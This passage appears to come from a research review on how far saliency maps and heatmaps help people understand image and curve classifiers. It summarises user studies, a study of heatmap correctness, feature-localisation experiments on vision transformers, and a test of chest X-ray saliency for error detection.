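In the wider literature, maps help with some tasks but not others. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. These percentages overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Benefits were more common when people judged the network than when they judged the image, and the choice of attribution method made little difference. The review did not exclude weak studies, so the percentages are only a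 rough guide.

Looking at many maps together may help people find cues that appear in only some images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that groups similar maps. If a hospital tag appears in a small share of the X-rays, the maps that highlight it may form their own group, which a person can inspect. This works only if the maps highlight the tag and the person recognises that the group shows a fault.

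### How much a correct map helps

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used abstract curves instead of images, which left viewers with almost no expectations. A simulated classifier sorted each curve by whether one section contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere by chance, so participants needed a heatmap to know which section mattered. The researchers divided 200 people into four groups and shifted the heatmap by a different amount for each group.

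| Overlap between heatmap and correct section | Correct predictions | Said they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Prediction accuracy was 62.5% with 85% overlap, too close to the accuracy with fully correct heatmaps to tell whether the difference was real. Chance was 50%, so heatmaps that were 70% correct barely helped people make predictions, but many people who saw them still believed they understood the classifier.

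Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could describe the rule. They knew where to look, but most did not work out that the rule depended on the shape of the curve there. The results may not transfer directly to photographs, where prior knowledge can help, and real maps have other errors besides being shifted. But the results are good evidence that faithfulness alone does not make a map informative.

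The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues is more encouraging about images. For features from six vision transformers, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap of each photograph. They then clicked where they thought the feature would appear in a new photograph. Median scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The scores, from the 377 people included in the analysis, show that participants learned something about many of the features.

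It is unclear how much of this came from the heatmaps, because everyone also saw the photographs and the synthetic image. The researchers scored each click against another heatmap, made by RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and measures the effect. The models ranked in broadly the same order with a different attribution method, but the heatmaps used for scoring were still estimates.

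Participants in the same study also wrote descriptions of features and rated their confidence. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between people's descriptions. Average confidence differed little between models, so the evidence is modest, but it fits the earlier finding that people can be confident about a map they have misread.

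In hospitals, people might naturally trust a diagnosis more when the map highlights the right part of the body. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this rule by calculation, without viewers. For two networks, they measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, using 303,768 decisions per network from three hospitals. Adding this measure to the network's own confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, maps that concentrated on the relevant area were associated with correct answers at one hospital and with errors at another.
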